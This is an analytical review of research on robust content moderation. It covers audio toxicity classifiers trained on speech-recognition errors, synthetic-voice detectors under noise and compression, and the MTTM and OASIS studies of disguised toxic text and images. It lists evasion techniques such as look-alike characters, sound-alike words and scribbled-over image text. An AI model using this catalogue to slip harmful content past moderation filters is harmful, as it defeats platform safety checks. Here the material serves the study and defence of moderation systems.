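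Wang and colleagues expect their list of alterations to go out of date, but argue that the procedure can remain useful. A service would study what users do, turn it into transformations, generate test clips, and retrain on the failures, repeating the process when users find something new. This is a reasonable way to run a moderation system, and with a training set of only 900 synthetic clips, each retraining takes little work. Noticing and describing the new tricks takes more effort. It required 20 annotators in the pilot study, and a new trick works until that is done. The argument also assumes that repeated retraining keeps helping without its side effects building up, but nobody has yet tested a second round. If each round raised false positives on altered harmless speech by a few percentage points, as this one seems to have done, a service could not repeat it many times without correcting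 for the increase.

The MTAM researchers also expect retraining to help the commercial services, because they consider the underlying models comparable. Their own observations make this doubtful. Unlike the Roblox classifier, most of those services appear to transcribe speech first, so their text classifiers never receive audio. The developer would have to make the speech recogniser more robust or train the text classifier on the recogniser's mistakes.

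## Training the text stage on speech-recognition errors: AudioGuard

AudioGuard, a system built by Kang and colleagues, scores both sound and transcript. They trained its text classifier on a speech recogniser's mistakes. This raised the classifier's accuracy on two sets of synthetic speech from 90.2% to 93.6% and from 93.2% to 95.9%, removing over a third of its errors on each. But both test sets are close to the training data, and Kang and colleagues didn't test the classifier on error-free text, so it's unclear whether it became more robust to recognition errors or just more accurate in general.

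### A sound path and a text path

SoundGuard, the sound path, scores the waveform for things a transcript leaves out, such as gunfire, screams, children's voices and the voices of more than 6,000 public figures. ContentGuard, the text path, transcribes the speech with OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-Large-v3 and passes the transcript to TextGuard. Kang and colleagues made TextGuard by training Gemma 3, a small Google language model, to label text as safe or as one of 15 kinds of harm. They based the training examples on written safety policies, following *PolyGuard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

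Rules then combine the two sets of scores. A rule against fake political statements, for example, might require a public figure's voice and misinformation together:

$$s_{\text{public figure}} \ge \tau_1 \quad\text{and}\quad c_{\text{misinformation}} \ge \tau_2$$

Here $s$ is a SoundGuard score, $c$ is a TextGuard score, and each $\tau$ is a threshold. If the speech recogniser mistranscribes the false claim, $c$ may fall below its threshold, and the rule then does not trigger even if SoundGuard has identified the voice correctly.

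### From text to speech and back

To make a training example with realistic errors, the developer starts with labelled text. A speech synthesizer reads it aloud, a recogniser transcribes the audio, and the developer adds the imperfect transcript to the training data with the original label. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which "What has a Lama determined to do?" was transcribed with "llama" for "Lama" and no question mark. The method is older than AudioGuard, since *Telephonetic* (2019) used it to prepare language models for transcripts.

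Random typing mistakes usually produce non-words, whereas the recogniser in the round trip tends to substitute real words that sound similar. Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022), in *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, compared training on typing errors with training on round-trip transcripts, using a system that finds passages answering a spoken question. Without either, the answer appeared in the top five passages for 41.9% of transcribed synthetic questions. Training on typing errors raised this to 46.8%, and training on round-trip transcripts to 54.8%.

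Even a few recognition errors can matter in moderation, because the evidence of harm may be in one or two words. Recognisers make most of their errors on rare words, according to *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026), and slurs and drug names are often rare. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) inserted one unsafe turn into synthetic conversations and asked language models to score each conversation's safety from 0 to 1. They measured sensitivity as the average drop in the safety score for unsafe conversations, taken at the severity level where that drop is smallest. Whisper-Large had a word error rate of only 1.95% on the unsafe turns, yet a text-only model's sensitivity fell from 0.457 to 0.282 when it received Whisper's transcripts instead of exact ones.

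Recognition errors matter much less when the evidence is spread throughout a recording. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026), seven models had an average F1 score of 0.992 on uncorrected transcripts and 0.995 on transcripts checked by a person. A scam call probably contains many signs of fraud, so losing a few words does little damage. Round-trip training should therefore help most with short remarks.

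### What the round trip leaves out

TextGuard trains on the transcripts produced by AudioGuard's round trip, whereas the classifier in the MTAM experiment trained on the altered sound itself. Training on transcripts can't make SoundGuard or the recogniser more robust, or restore the tone of voice that transcription loses. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) reports better moderation of video and live streams when a model received audio instead of transcripts, which suggests that the lost information matters in practice.

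The recogniser's errors also depend on the audio. Heavy echo or a shifted pitch may cause quite different errors from those it makes on a clear synthetic voice. Developers can add accents or background noise to the speech before transcribing it, as the survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) describes, but Kang and colleagues don't report doing this.

If the recogniser removes the only harmful word, the transcript becomes harmless but is still labelled harmful. Kang and colleagues don't describe checking the training transcripts for this.

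### The comparison with and without the round trip

Kang and colleagues tested TextGuard on the two speech splits of AudioSafetyBench, their own benchmark, with and without round-trip training. The table also lists conditions for which they published no such comparison.

| Test condition | Similarity to the training noise | TextGuard accuracy without → with round-trip training |
|---|---|---|
| Speech split: synthetic voices | Very close | 90.2% → 93.6% |
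| ElevenLabs split: voices from a commercial generator | Close | 93.2% → 95.9% |
| Speech split with added background noise | Less close | Not reported |
| AdvWave: speech altered by an automatic attack | Different | Not reported → 100% |
| Human speech | Different | Not reported |

The gains are probably not sampling error. About 550 independent clips per split would be enough to distinguish them from chance, and the benchmark has 8,550 English examples for testing content, though the paper doesn't give the size of each split. But the paper reports only one result for each version, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

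Google's Gemini 3 scored 93.4% on the content of the Speech split. TextGuard scored lower without round-trip training and about the same with it.

Both splits strongly favour the method because their test items were made in the same way as the training examples. A synthesizer turned text into speech, and a recogniser then transcribed it. The ElevenLabs voices may come from a synthesizer that wasn't used in TextGuard's training, but the paper doesn't name the synthesizer used to make the training examples.

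The gain may be larger than it would be in ordinary traffic because Kang and colleagues kept only harmful clips that existing transcript-based moderation missed when the transcripts contained ordinary errors. Such clips probably leave more room for improvement than a typical sample of harmful speech.

### Robustness or overall accuracy

Measuring robustness would require testing both versions of TextGuard on the exact text as well as on the transcripts, because the published results fit two explanations. If both versions scored 95% on exact text, accuracy on the transcripts would be 4.8 percentage points lower before round-trip training and 1.4 points lower afterwards, a large gain in robustness. But if accuracy on exact text rose from 92% to 95.4%, the gap would be 1.8 points both times, and the classifier would have become better at moderation without becoming more robust to recognition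 errors.

The second possibility is realistic because Whisper makes few errors on clear synthetic speech. If it gets 2% of words wrong and the errors are independent, only about a third of 20-word transcripts contain any error. Many round-trip examples would be almost exact copies of the originals, so part of the gain could come from additional training on the same material. Comparison with a second model given the same amount of extra training on unaltered text would show how large that part is.

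Ravichander and colleagues did include a test on exact text, for a model that answers written questions about a passage. They measured F1, here the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Round-trip training raised F1 from 67.1 to 75.9 on transcripts of human speech and lowered it from 84.7 to 83.4 on exact text. The loss from recognition errors therefore shrank from 17.5 points to 7.5. The training transcripts came from a different and much less accurate recogniser than the test transcripts, so the benefit did not depend on training and testing with the same recogniser.

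Some of that benefit came from handling missing punctuation better. On exact questions without punctuation, the retrained model scored 82.7 and the original 79.2. A developer could probably get much of this part of the benefit by deleting punctuation from the training text, without synthesizing any speech.

### Noise, accents and human voices

The AudioGuard paper does include a test with overlapping noise, in which the researchers mixed one of ten background recordings into each clip of the Speech split. AudioGuard's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3%, Gemini 3's from 35.7% to 35.5%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-Audio from 28.9% to 27.4%. AudioGuard lost the most percentage points but remained far more accurate than the other two.

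We can't attribute this result to the round trip because the researchers tested only the complete system. They counted an answer as correct only if both the sound label and the content label were right, so the drop could come from either path.

The joint scores may not include the text path. Without added noise, each of the six systems has the same joint score and sound-only score on the Speech split, to three decimal places. If a joint score requires both labels to be right, the two could match only if every content error fell on a clip whose sound label was also wrong. That is very unlikely for six systems with content error rates between 6% and 48%. On the ElevenLabs split, AudioGuard's joint score is 89.0% and its sound score is 79.0%, which is impossible if both labels must be right. If the "joint" scores on these splits are really sound scores, the noise test measures how well SoundGuard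 recognises voices in noise and doesn't test TextGuard.

The 100% accuracy on AdvWave is also weak evidence that the training improved robustness, because Gemini 3 reached 100% there too and the paper has no score for TextGuard without the round trip.

Evidence on human speech has to come from other tasks. Sidiropoulos and colleagues had four people with French, Greek, Indian and Russian accents record 700 questions. After they trained their system on transcripts of a synthetic American voice, the share of human recordings for which it found the answer in its top five passages rose from 16.6% to 30%. For synthetic versions of the same questions, the share rose from 38.9% to 55.4%. Most of the gain carried over to human speech, but the retrained system still did worse on human speech than the original did on synthetic speech.

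Their recogniser was much weaker than Whisper, with a word error rate of about 40% on the human recordings. A modern system would probably lose less accuracy to begin with and so gain less from the training. The difference between synthetic and human speech still matters, because *Synthetic Twins* (2026) warns that models with almost perfect results on synthetic audio can do poorly on real recordings.

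### Harmless speech that sounds harmful

AudioSafetyBench contains 4,275 examples of unsafe English content and the same number of harmless examples that are easy to mistake for harmful. The harmless examples include news reports, historical discussions, safety training and entertainment, such as a film with sirens in it. They are a much harder test for false positives than a random sample of polite conversation. Three annotators checked the examples, and the benchmark includes only those on which all three agreed.

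Some speech can't be recognized as harmless from a transcript alone. *AOR-Bench* (2026), another benchmark, consists of speech whose words seem harmful but whose background sounds make it harmless. A text classifier doesn't receive the background sounds, so more training on recognition errors wouldn't help it with these clips.

Kang and colleagues have the examples needed to measure TextGuard's false-positive rate, but they don't report it, with or without the round trip. If the Speech split has equal numbers of harmful and harmless clips, the 93.6% accuracy after round-trip training means that the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to 12.8%, down from 19.6% before. The false-positive rate could still have risen, for example from 4% to 10% if the miss rate fell from 15.6% to 2.8%.

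At those rates, a service with a million clips, 1% of them harmful, would catch 1,280 more harmful clips and raise 59,400 more false alarms. The actual change may be much better, and ordinary harmless speech should cause fewer errors than these difficult examples. Kang and colleagues could calculate both rates from the tests they have already run.

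## Detecting synthetic voices after noise and compression: training with and without augmentation

A synthetic-speech detector is a classifier that estimates whether the voice in a recording is real or computer-generated. Platforms can use one to label or remove fake recordings. These detectors are useful for studying augmentation because echo, background noise and file compression alter recordings on their way to a platform, even when nobody is trying to evade detection. The clips in the MTAM experiment, by contrast, imitated deliberate attempts to get toxic speech past moderation.

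Compression is probably a harder problem for detecting synthetic voices than for detecting toxic speech. Toxic words usually survive compression, but a synthetic voice detector may depend on faint traces that the speech generator left in the sound. A codec, the software that compresses and decompresses audio, saves space by discarding detail that listeners don't miss, which can include these traces.

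Training on compressed speech has generally lowered error rates on the codecs used in training and, to a lesser extent, on others. It has helped less on recordings from the internet. In one experiment, training on seven codecs barely improved detection on compressed clips from the internet and more than doubled the error rate on uncompressed ones.

### The equal error rate

Most studies of these detectors report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate (the share of fake clips labelled real) equals the false-positive rate (the share of real clips labelled fake). A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and random guessing gives 50%.

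If 1% of uploads are fake, an EER of 5% means about five false alarms for every fake caught. Testers also normally choose a new threshold for each test condition, but a platform has to set its threshold in advance. If compression pushes every score towards "fake" by the same amount, the EER stays the same but the platform flags more real speech as fake. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) kept the threshold fixed and evened out the loudness of recordings, which imitates some effects of compression. The detectors became more likely to flag real speech as fake.

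### Ten detectors and eighteen alterations

Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, tested five detectors designed for deepfake detection and five built on foundation models (large models pretrained on general audio). They used WaveFake, which contains about 196 hours of synthetic speech imitating a single speaker, made with six vocoders (the part of a speech generator that produces the final sound). On clean test clips, nine of the ten detectors had an equal error rate (EER) below 1.3%, and RawNet2 had 5.8%.

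The researchers then altered the test clips in eighteen ways, grouped as noise, modification and compression. They focused on alterations mild enough to keep an automatic score of perceived quality at 3 or more out of 5, so the clips should still have sounded acceptable to a listener.

Noise had little effect on most detectors. Modification and compression did more damage, especially compression by neural codecs, which use trained neural networks to compress and rebuild the sound. Even an echo with a very short delay cut the Wave2Vec2 detector's accuracy from 98.7% to 55.8% and HuBERT's from 99.3% to 82.3%. Foundation models generally did better than purpose-built detectors, and larger versions of Whisper did better than smaller ones, though the gains shrank as size increased.

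Li and colleagues reasonably used a single dataset to isolate the effect of the alterations. But the training and test clips share a speaker and a set of vocoders, so the near-perfect scores on clean audio are weak evidence about performance on new voices.

### One detector, with and without augmentation

Li and colleagues fine-tuned their Wave2Vec2BERT detector both with and without augmentation. For the augmentation they picked four alterations that had proved particularly difficult.

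| Group | In the augmentation | Only in testing | Reported effect of augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | None | White noise, background sounds, background music | Already robust; accuracy varied less |
| Modification | Pitch shift, time stretching | Autotune, echo, high-pass and low-pass filters, smoothing, inserted silence | Noticeable improvement |
| Compression | Opus, EnCodec | MP3, reduced bit depth, AudioDec, FACodec, DAC | Largest improvement |

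The paper presents this comparison as a chart and describes the results by group, without figures, so readers can't compare the gains on trained and held-out alterations. The improvement in the compression group could come entirely from Opus and EnCodec, the two codecs in the augmentation. If accuracy on those two rose from 70% to 98% and accuracy on the other five didn't change, the group average would rise by eight points. Noise was the only group entirely absent from the augmentation, and the detector had little room to improve on it. This experiment is therefore weak support for the abstract's statement that augmentation can improve robustness to "unseen corruptions", though the statement may well be right.

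The paper also doesn't report the augmented detector's accuracy on clean audio. Without augmentation, that accuracy was 99.96%, so augmentation could hardly have raised it but might have lowered it.

### Codecs left out of training

A later experiment does allow a comparison between codecs used in training and held-out codecs. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) trained a detector on ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset of real and fake speech. They passed both kinds of speech through neural codecs and kept the original real or fake labels. They trained one version without codec-processed speech, seven versions with one codec each, and another with all seven.

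The versions with codec training also had an extra term in their loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + 0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, computed on both the original clip and its compressed copy. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is the distance between the model's internal representations of the two, so training pushes the model to represent them alike. The results therefore measure the combined effect of augmentation and this extra term.

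The table gives EERs on three test datasets. The rows for one codec are averages over the seven versions, calculated from the published results.

| Codecs in training | Test clips | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | Fake-or-Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uncompressed | 0.3% | 8.3% | 11.4% |
| One | Uncompressed | 0.5% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| All seven | Uncompressed | 1.1% | 18.0% | 2.2% |
| None | Seven neural codecs | 6.9% | 23.5% | 41.9% |
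| One | The codec used in training | 3.2% | 19.3% | 26.5% |
| One | The other six codecs | 6.0% | 21.8% | 31.2% |
| All seven | The same seven codecs | 5.2% | 23.4% | 9.8% |

Training on one codec also improved detection on the others. The gain on held-out codecs was about 25% of the gain on the trained codec for ASVspoof 2019, 40% for In-the-Wild and 70% for Fake-or-Real. The size of the improvement depended heavily on which codec was used for training. On Fake-or-Real, training on SNAC cut the average EER across all seven codecs from 41.9% to 22.4%, while training on DAC cut it only to 38.5%.

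Abdullah and colleagues consider the version trained on all seven codecs the best overall. Averaged over the three datasets, it cut the EER under neural compression from 24.1% to 12.8%, but nearly 95% of that drop comes from Fake-or-Real. In-the-Wild, which consists of recordings of public figures collected online, is probably closer to what a platform receives. On that dataset, training on all seven codecs did not really improve the EER under neural compression and made it much higher on uncompressed clips. The version trained only on the codec HiggsV2 did better, with an EER of 7.3% on uncompressed clips and 19.3% under neural compression.

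The results on MP3, AAC and Opus, which none of the versions were trained on, follow the same pattern. At the lowest bitrate, training on all seven neural codecs cut the EER on Fake-or-Real from 35.8% to 7.4% but left it at about 25% on In-the-Wild. At the highest bitrate, where compression does little damage, the same training raised the EER on In-the-Wild from 7.8% to 18.0%.

### Which label compressed speech should have

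Neural codecs make labelling harder because many speech generators use a codec's decoder to produce the final audio. The same traces can therefore appear in fake speech and in a real voice message that an app has compressed. Some developers pass real speech through a neural codec and label it fake, as an easy substitute for speech from generators they can't access. Abdullah and colleagues found that detectors trained this way were the most fragile. One had an EER of 1.0% on uncompressed Fake-or-Real clips and an average of 51.2% after neural compression, which is no better than chance.

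*How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (Xiao, Lux and colleagues, 2026) compared the two labels directly. The detector had an EER of 22.1% at separating compressed real speech from fakes. When about half the real training clips were replaced with copies passed through EnCodec and still labeled "real", the EER fell to 15.0%. When the copies were labeled "fake", it rose to 27.4%. The "real" label also helped on codecs outside the augmentation. For example, it lowered the EER on speech compressed with Mimi from 31.0% to 24.5%. But these codecs weren't entirely new to the detector, because its training data included fakes from generators that use them.

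Training a detector to label codec-compressed real speech as "real" can make some fakes harder to catch. After training on real speech compressed with Mimi, the detector's EER on fakes from CSM, a generator that uses Mimi, rose from 7.5% to 14.3%. Platforms therefore face a trade-off, because a detector that learns to ignore a codec's traces can no longer use them as evidence of a fake. A change in EER also doesn't show whether errors are increasing on real speech or on fakes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that heavy compression with DAC and EnCodec mainly caused errors on real speech, while the codec X-Codec caused more errors on fakes.

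### Recordings from real platforms

Simulated damage may differ from what platforms do to a recording. Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 254 hours of real and fake speech from Bilibili, YouTube, Douyin and Ximalaya for *Fake Speech Wild*. Their best detector, trained on three public datasets, had an EER of 9.6% on the In-the-Wild dataset and 17.2% on the new recordings.

Augmentation with noise, music, background speech and simulated room echo cut the EER on In-the-Wild to 3.6% but raised the EER on the platform recordings to 19.1%. All seven augmentation settings the researchers tried did worse on the platform recordings than no augmentation, with EERs of up to 27.4%. The setting with noise and echo helped on Douyin and Ximalaya but made the detector worse on Bilibili and YouTube.

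Adding about 20,000 clips from the platforms to the training data worked better, cutting the EER from 17.2% to 12.6%. Augmenting the public data with noise and echo then lowered it to 11.6%. The researchers kept each account's recordings in a single split, so the detector couldn't score better by recognizing an account. But all four platforms were in both training and testing, so the gain might not extend to other platforms.

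Codec augmentation has also brought little or no improvement on ASVspoof 5, a large benchmark that includes compressed speech. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) reports no improvement from adding a randomly compressed copy of each training clip, possibly because the training data already contained some compression. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025), most errors came from compressed real speech, yet adding EnCodec compression to the training data had little effect. Adding noise, room echo and other distortions did help.

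### Cleaning the audio first

A platform could leave the detector as it is and use speech enhancement software to remove noise and restore clarity before classifying a recording. Li and colleagues report that enhancement improved detection on altered audio.

Enhancement can also cause errors, because most modern tools rebuild the speech with neural networks, much as a speech generator does. In *AUDDT* (2025), a benchmark covering many datasets, a detector labelled 82% of enhanced real speech as fake. On a platform where most uploads are real, that error rate would make the detector useless. Removing noise may also remove the traces that reveal a fake. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) found that denoised audio was often harder to classify than noisy audio, and one fine-tuned detector had an EER of 32.4% on it. Other detectors were hardly affected, so a platform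 would need to test enhancement with its own detector.

Training on processed speech may prevent the false alarms. *GLAD* (2026) describes a processing step that changes the sound considerably but leaves the speech largely intelligible. A detector trained without such processing classified only 278 of 500 processed real clips as real, while the same detector trained with it classified all 500 correctly. All the clips in this test were real, though, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored just as well.

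A platform that controls its own codec can also retrain it to preserve the evidence that detectors use. Kim and colleagues did this with DAC, and at a very low bitrate it lowered the EER by up to 49.8 percentage points, with comparable sound quality.

### How current detectors perform

Lysikova, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing*, introduced RuASD, a benchmark with fake speech from 37 Russian-language speech generators and real speech from ten collections. They tested nine publicly available detectors without retraining them. The table gives the EERs for four of them.

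| Detector | Clean | MP3 | Noise | Room echo | Noise and room echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCM-ADD | 14.3% | 18.7% | 29.2% | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| Arena-500M | 19.9% | 17.1% | 36.0% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 22.8% | 27.0% | 29.2% | 33.1% | 36.5% |
| Res2TCNGuard | 37.3% | 32.2% | 33.0% | 33.2% | 32.4% |

TCM-ADD was the best of the nine detectors on clean clips but did no better than chance when noise and echo were combined. Res2TCNGuard was the worst on clean clips and the best with noise and echo combined, but it was wrong about a third of the time whatever happened to the audio, so it was hardly robust in a useful sense. A detector combining the speech model XLS-R with a classifier called SLS had an EER of at least 45% under every alteration, even MP3 compression. In Abdullah and colleagues' tests, light compression barely affected a detector of the same design, so the RuASD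 setup may have been faulty.

Noise doesn't always make detection worse. In *VoxENES 2026* (2026), MP3 compression raised one detector's equal error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%, while white noise lowered it to 17.4%.

The newest detectors do far better on ASVspoof 5. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports accuracy between 99.69% and 99.99% under twelve conditions, including MP3, EnCodec, telephone and Bluetooth. For the detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), the codec mattered less than the method used to make the fake, with EERs ranging from 2.9% to 4.5% across codecs and from 0.5% to 7.7% across methods.

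ASVspoof 5 also includes fakes altered by Malafide, an attack that learns a sound filter to fool a particular detector. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) notes that augmentation usually uses random filters, codecs or noise, and proposes training on learned filters instead. The Malafide clips in ASVspoof 5 are fixed and were made before ARCAS 290M existed, so high accuracy on them doesn't show how well ARCAS 290M would detect fakes altered by filters learned to fool it.

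## Adding 300 missed examples to a text classifier: the MTTM experiment

MTTM is the text method that its developers later extended to audio as MTAM. Wang and colleagues presented it in May 2023 at ICSE, a software engineering conference, with an early and very optimistic result. After they retrained a classifier of abusive tweets on 300 altered tweets it had missed, its average miss rate on altered abusive tweets fell from 58.5% to 2.4%, and its accuracy on unaltered tweets hardly changed.

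All 300 added tweets were toxic, so the classifier may have learned to treat alteration itself as a sign of toxicity. Only a test on altered harmless tweets could reveal this, and the experiment didn't include one.

### Eleven kinds of alteration

The researchers drew 2,000 messages from four public datasets in English and Chinese. Three annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic and found that someone had deliberately altered 121 of the toxic ones. From those 121 messages, the researchers derived eleven transformations:

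- **Characters:** look-alike characters, characters split in two or merged into one, extra characters, masked characters, and swapped letters.
- **Words:** words in another language, words that sound the same, abbreviations, and words broken up by spaces.
- **Sentences:** harmless sentences placed next to the toxic one.

Sound-alike words were the most common alteration, appearing in 36% of the altered messages. Merged characters appeared in one message, and the results exclude them because every system caught them.

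Two annotators rated 1,100 altered messages, which averaged 4.51 out of 5 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. The researchers didn't ask separately whether readers could still make out the altered words, though they did later for MTAM. This omission matters most for abbreviations, because the software reduces English words to their initials, and a reader may not be able to guess an insult from its first letter.

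### Commercial services in 2023

The researchers tested three commercial services on messages that each service had flagged in unaltered form. The table gives the results for abusive language.

| Service | Unaltered messages flagged | Miss rate by type of alteration | Miss rate for combined alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective | 1,306 of 1,633 | 19.4% to 83.9% | 75.1% |
| Baidu | 985 of 1,515 | 0% to 38.0% | 30.5% |
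| Huawei | 598 of 1,515 | 0% to 77.4% | 79.8% |

Perspective did worst on abbreviations, Baidu on words in another language, and Huawei on sound-alike words. As in the MTAM tests, these rates exclude messages that a service missed before they were altered. Huawei flagged only 598 of the 1,515 unaltered abusive messages. If combined alterations hid 79.8% of those 598, it would catch about 121, or 8% of the total.

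These figures describe the services as they were in early 2023, and researchers will soon be unable to repeat the test on Perspective. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will close the service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped taking new usage requests after February 2026.

### The retraining experiment

Because customers can't retrain commercial services, the researchers built their own classifier from BERT, a general-purpose language model that developers often adapt for classification. They used 60% of a dataset of 24,802 tweets for training, 20% for choosing the best version and 20% for testing. They then altered tweets and picked 300 at random from those that fooled the classifier. In a single round of adversarial training, they labelled these toxic, added them to the original training set and trained again with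 the same settings. The 300 tweets made up about 2% of the new training set.

| Alteration | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Split characters | 49.5% | 1.4% |
| Extra characters (symbols) | 56.1% | 2.5% |
| Extra characters (letters) | 56.1% | 2.5% |
| Masked characters | 43.9% | 2.5% |
| Swapped letters | 45.6% | 3.0% |
| Words in another language | 76.2% | 5.9% |
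| Sound-alike words | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| Abbreviations | 76.2% | 2.2% |
| Words broken up by spaces | 71.3% | 2.0% |
| Harmless sentences added | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Combinations | 81.4% | 3.5% |

The paper doesn't give the number of test tweets in each row, but the falls are so large and consistent that chance can't plausibly explain them.

Accuracy on unaltered tweets fell from 91.5% to 91.2%. That is around 15 more errors on a test set of about 4,960 tweets, which could easily be ordinary variation between training runs. In the conference abstract, Wang and colleagues give an "identical accuracy" of 92.4% before and after. The two versions may describe different runs, but both show little or no loss of accuracy.

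As with AudioGuard, however, false positives could have increased without a large drop in accuracy. If 1,000 of the test tweets were harmless, 100 more false positives and 85 fewer misses would lower accuracy by the same 0.3 percentage points but raise the false-positive rate by 10 points.

### The same twenty words in training and testing

The test may also have been easier than it looks, because MTTM altered the same words in both the training and test examples. For each dataset, it picks the 20 words most characteristic of toxic messages and alters them wherever they occur.

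For several alterations, including look-alike characters and translation, the software also gives each word a single altered form. Twenty words and eleven alterations make only 220 pairs, so 300 tweets could cover many of them. The classifier could then catch a test tweet because it had trained on the same disguised word. BERT can learn such words easily because it splits an unfamiliar spelling into familiar pieces instead of discarding it.

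Learning to recognize a list of disguised insults is useful, but much narrower than learning to handle altered text in general. The researchers could have measured the difference by testing the retrained classifier on other words. They had already generated alterations for up to 50 words in a separate analysis, and using more than 20 exposed more errors in the systems they tested.

As with MTAM, versions of the same text may have been in both the training and test data, because the paper doesn't state which part of the data the 300 tweets came from. The researchers also didn't attack the retrained model. Before retraining, two automatic searches for changes that would fool their BERT classifier had succeeded 65.0% and 47.8% of the time.

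### Alteration as a sign of toxicity

Training rewards a classifier for using anything that helps predict the label, whether or not it has to do with meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define a spurious correlation as a feature $A$ whose presence changes the probability of a label $Y$ in the training data:

$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$$

Among the 300 tweets that MTTM added, the probability of "toxic" given an alteration was 1.

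A simplified classifier shows why this could cause trouble. Suppose its score for a tweet is

$$s(x) = m(x) + w\,a(x)$$

where $m(x)$ depends on the tweet's meaning, $a(x)$ is 1 for an altered tweet and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is a weight that the classifier learns. A higher score means "more likely toxic". Raising $w$ lowers the loss on all 300 added tweets, because all of them are toxic. It has no effect on unaltered tweets, where $a(x) = 0$. Training therefore pushes $w$ up, and nothing in the data pushes it back down.

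This is also why tests on unaltered tweets or on altered toxic tweets can't reveal the problem. Accuracy on unaltered tweets is the same for every value of $w$, and a higher $w$ only lowers the miss rate on altered toxic tweets.

BERT has no single feature that marks text as altered, but odd characters and broken words could serve the same purpose. The effect would probably vary between alterations. Many harmless tweets contain abbreviations and misspellings, so the original training data would make the classifier less likely to flag those. Look-alike characters from other alphabets are presumably much rarer in ordinary English tweets. The miss rate for look-alike characters fell to zero, while the rate for foreign words, which look like normal text, stayed the highest at 5.9%. That pattern fits the explanation, but it would also fit a classifier that had simply memorized the disguised words.

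For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. The services often relied on the names of social groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech, and they wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate. If MTTM's classifier similarly learned to rely on alterations, it would wrongly flag text from people who mix two languages or make typing errors.

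### The test that would settle it

Ravuru and Srivastava look for this kind of reliance by testing a classifier on items that have the suspicious feature but not the label that usually goes with it. For MTTM, these would be altered harmless tweets. The tester would compare two false-positive rates:

$$P(\hat y = \text{toxic} \mid \text{harmless, altered}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\hat y = \text{toxic} \mid \text{harmless, unaltered})$$

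The tester would have to run this test on both the original and the retrained classifier, because the original may already flag some altered harmless text. If the gap between the two rates grew from 1 percentage point before retraining to 40 afterwards, much of the apparent robustness would come from flagging alterations. If the gap stayed at 1 point, this explanation would be wrong. The tester would also have to alter ordinary words, since harmless tweets seldom contain MTTM's 20 target words.

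Large gains are possible without this shortcut. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of matched toxic and neutral sentences and altered both in the same ways, so an alteration gave no clue to the label. One of their classifiers had an F1 score of 53.7 on altered sentences after training on plain ones, and 89.6 after training on altered ones. Its score on plain sentences also rose, from 95.1 to 96.3. Half of the altered sentences were neutral, so a classifier that flagged them all would have scored no more than 67.

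Altering both harmful and harmless examples doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate, though. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a model that screens requests to AI systems and was trained on altered examples of both kinds. On altered Russian requests, it missed 13% of the harmful ones, the lowest rate among the fifteen models compared in detail. But it also flagged 13% of the altered harmless requests, compared with about 2% of the unaltered ones, perhaps just because altered text is harder to judge.

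### Text inside images: OASIS

People can also hide toxic text from a filter by posting it as a picture. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, extended their method to such pictures and called the result OASIS. From 5,000 social media images, they found 240 that were toxic and deliberately altered, and derived 21 rules. Some rules change features of the characters, such as font or colour, and others change the layout or the whole picture. Scribbling over the text was by far the most common, at 46%. Some rules got every tested image past at least one of five commercial services.

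The researchers retrained a two-stage system in which Tesseract, an open-source program, reads the text in an image and a BERT classifier then classifies it as toxic or not. They collected 1,000 altered images that fooled the system and retrained Tesseract to read them correctly. They then labelled all the text from these images toxic and added it to BERT's training data.

The average miss rate across the 20 rules reported fell from 84% to 14%. The remaining misses were less evenly spread than in MTTM. The rate fell from 100% to 10% for changed fonts, but only to 36% for mirrored pictures, which the researchers say are hard for people to read too. They describe accuracy on unaltered data as "on par" with the original but give no figure.

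The "before" results may belong to a different classifier. In all 20 rows, they are identical to the rates the paper reports elsewhere for HateXplain, a ready-made model, although the researchers describe training their own BERT model for this experiment. Two classifiers could have identical rates if every miss came from Tesseract misreading the image. Otherwise, part of the improvement may come from the difference between the two models.

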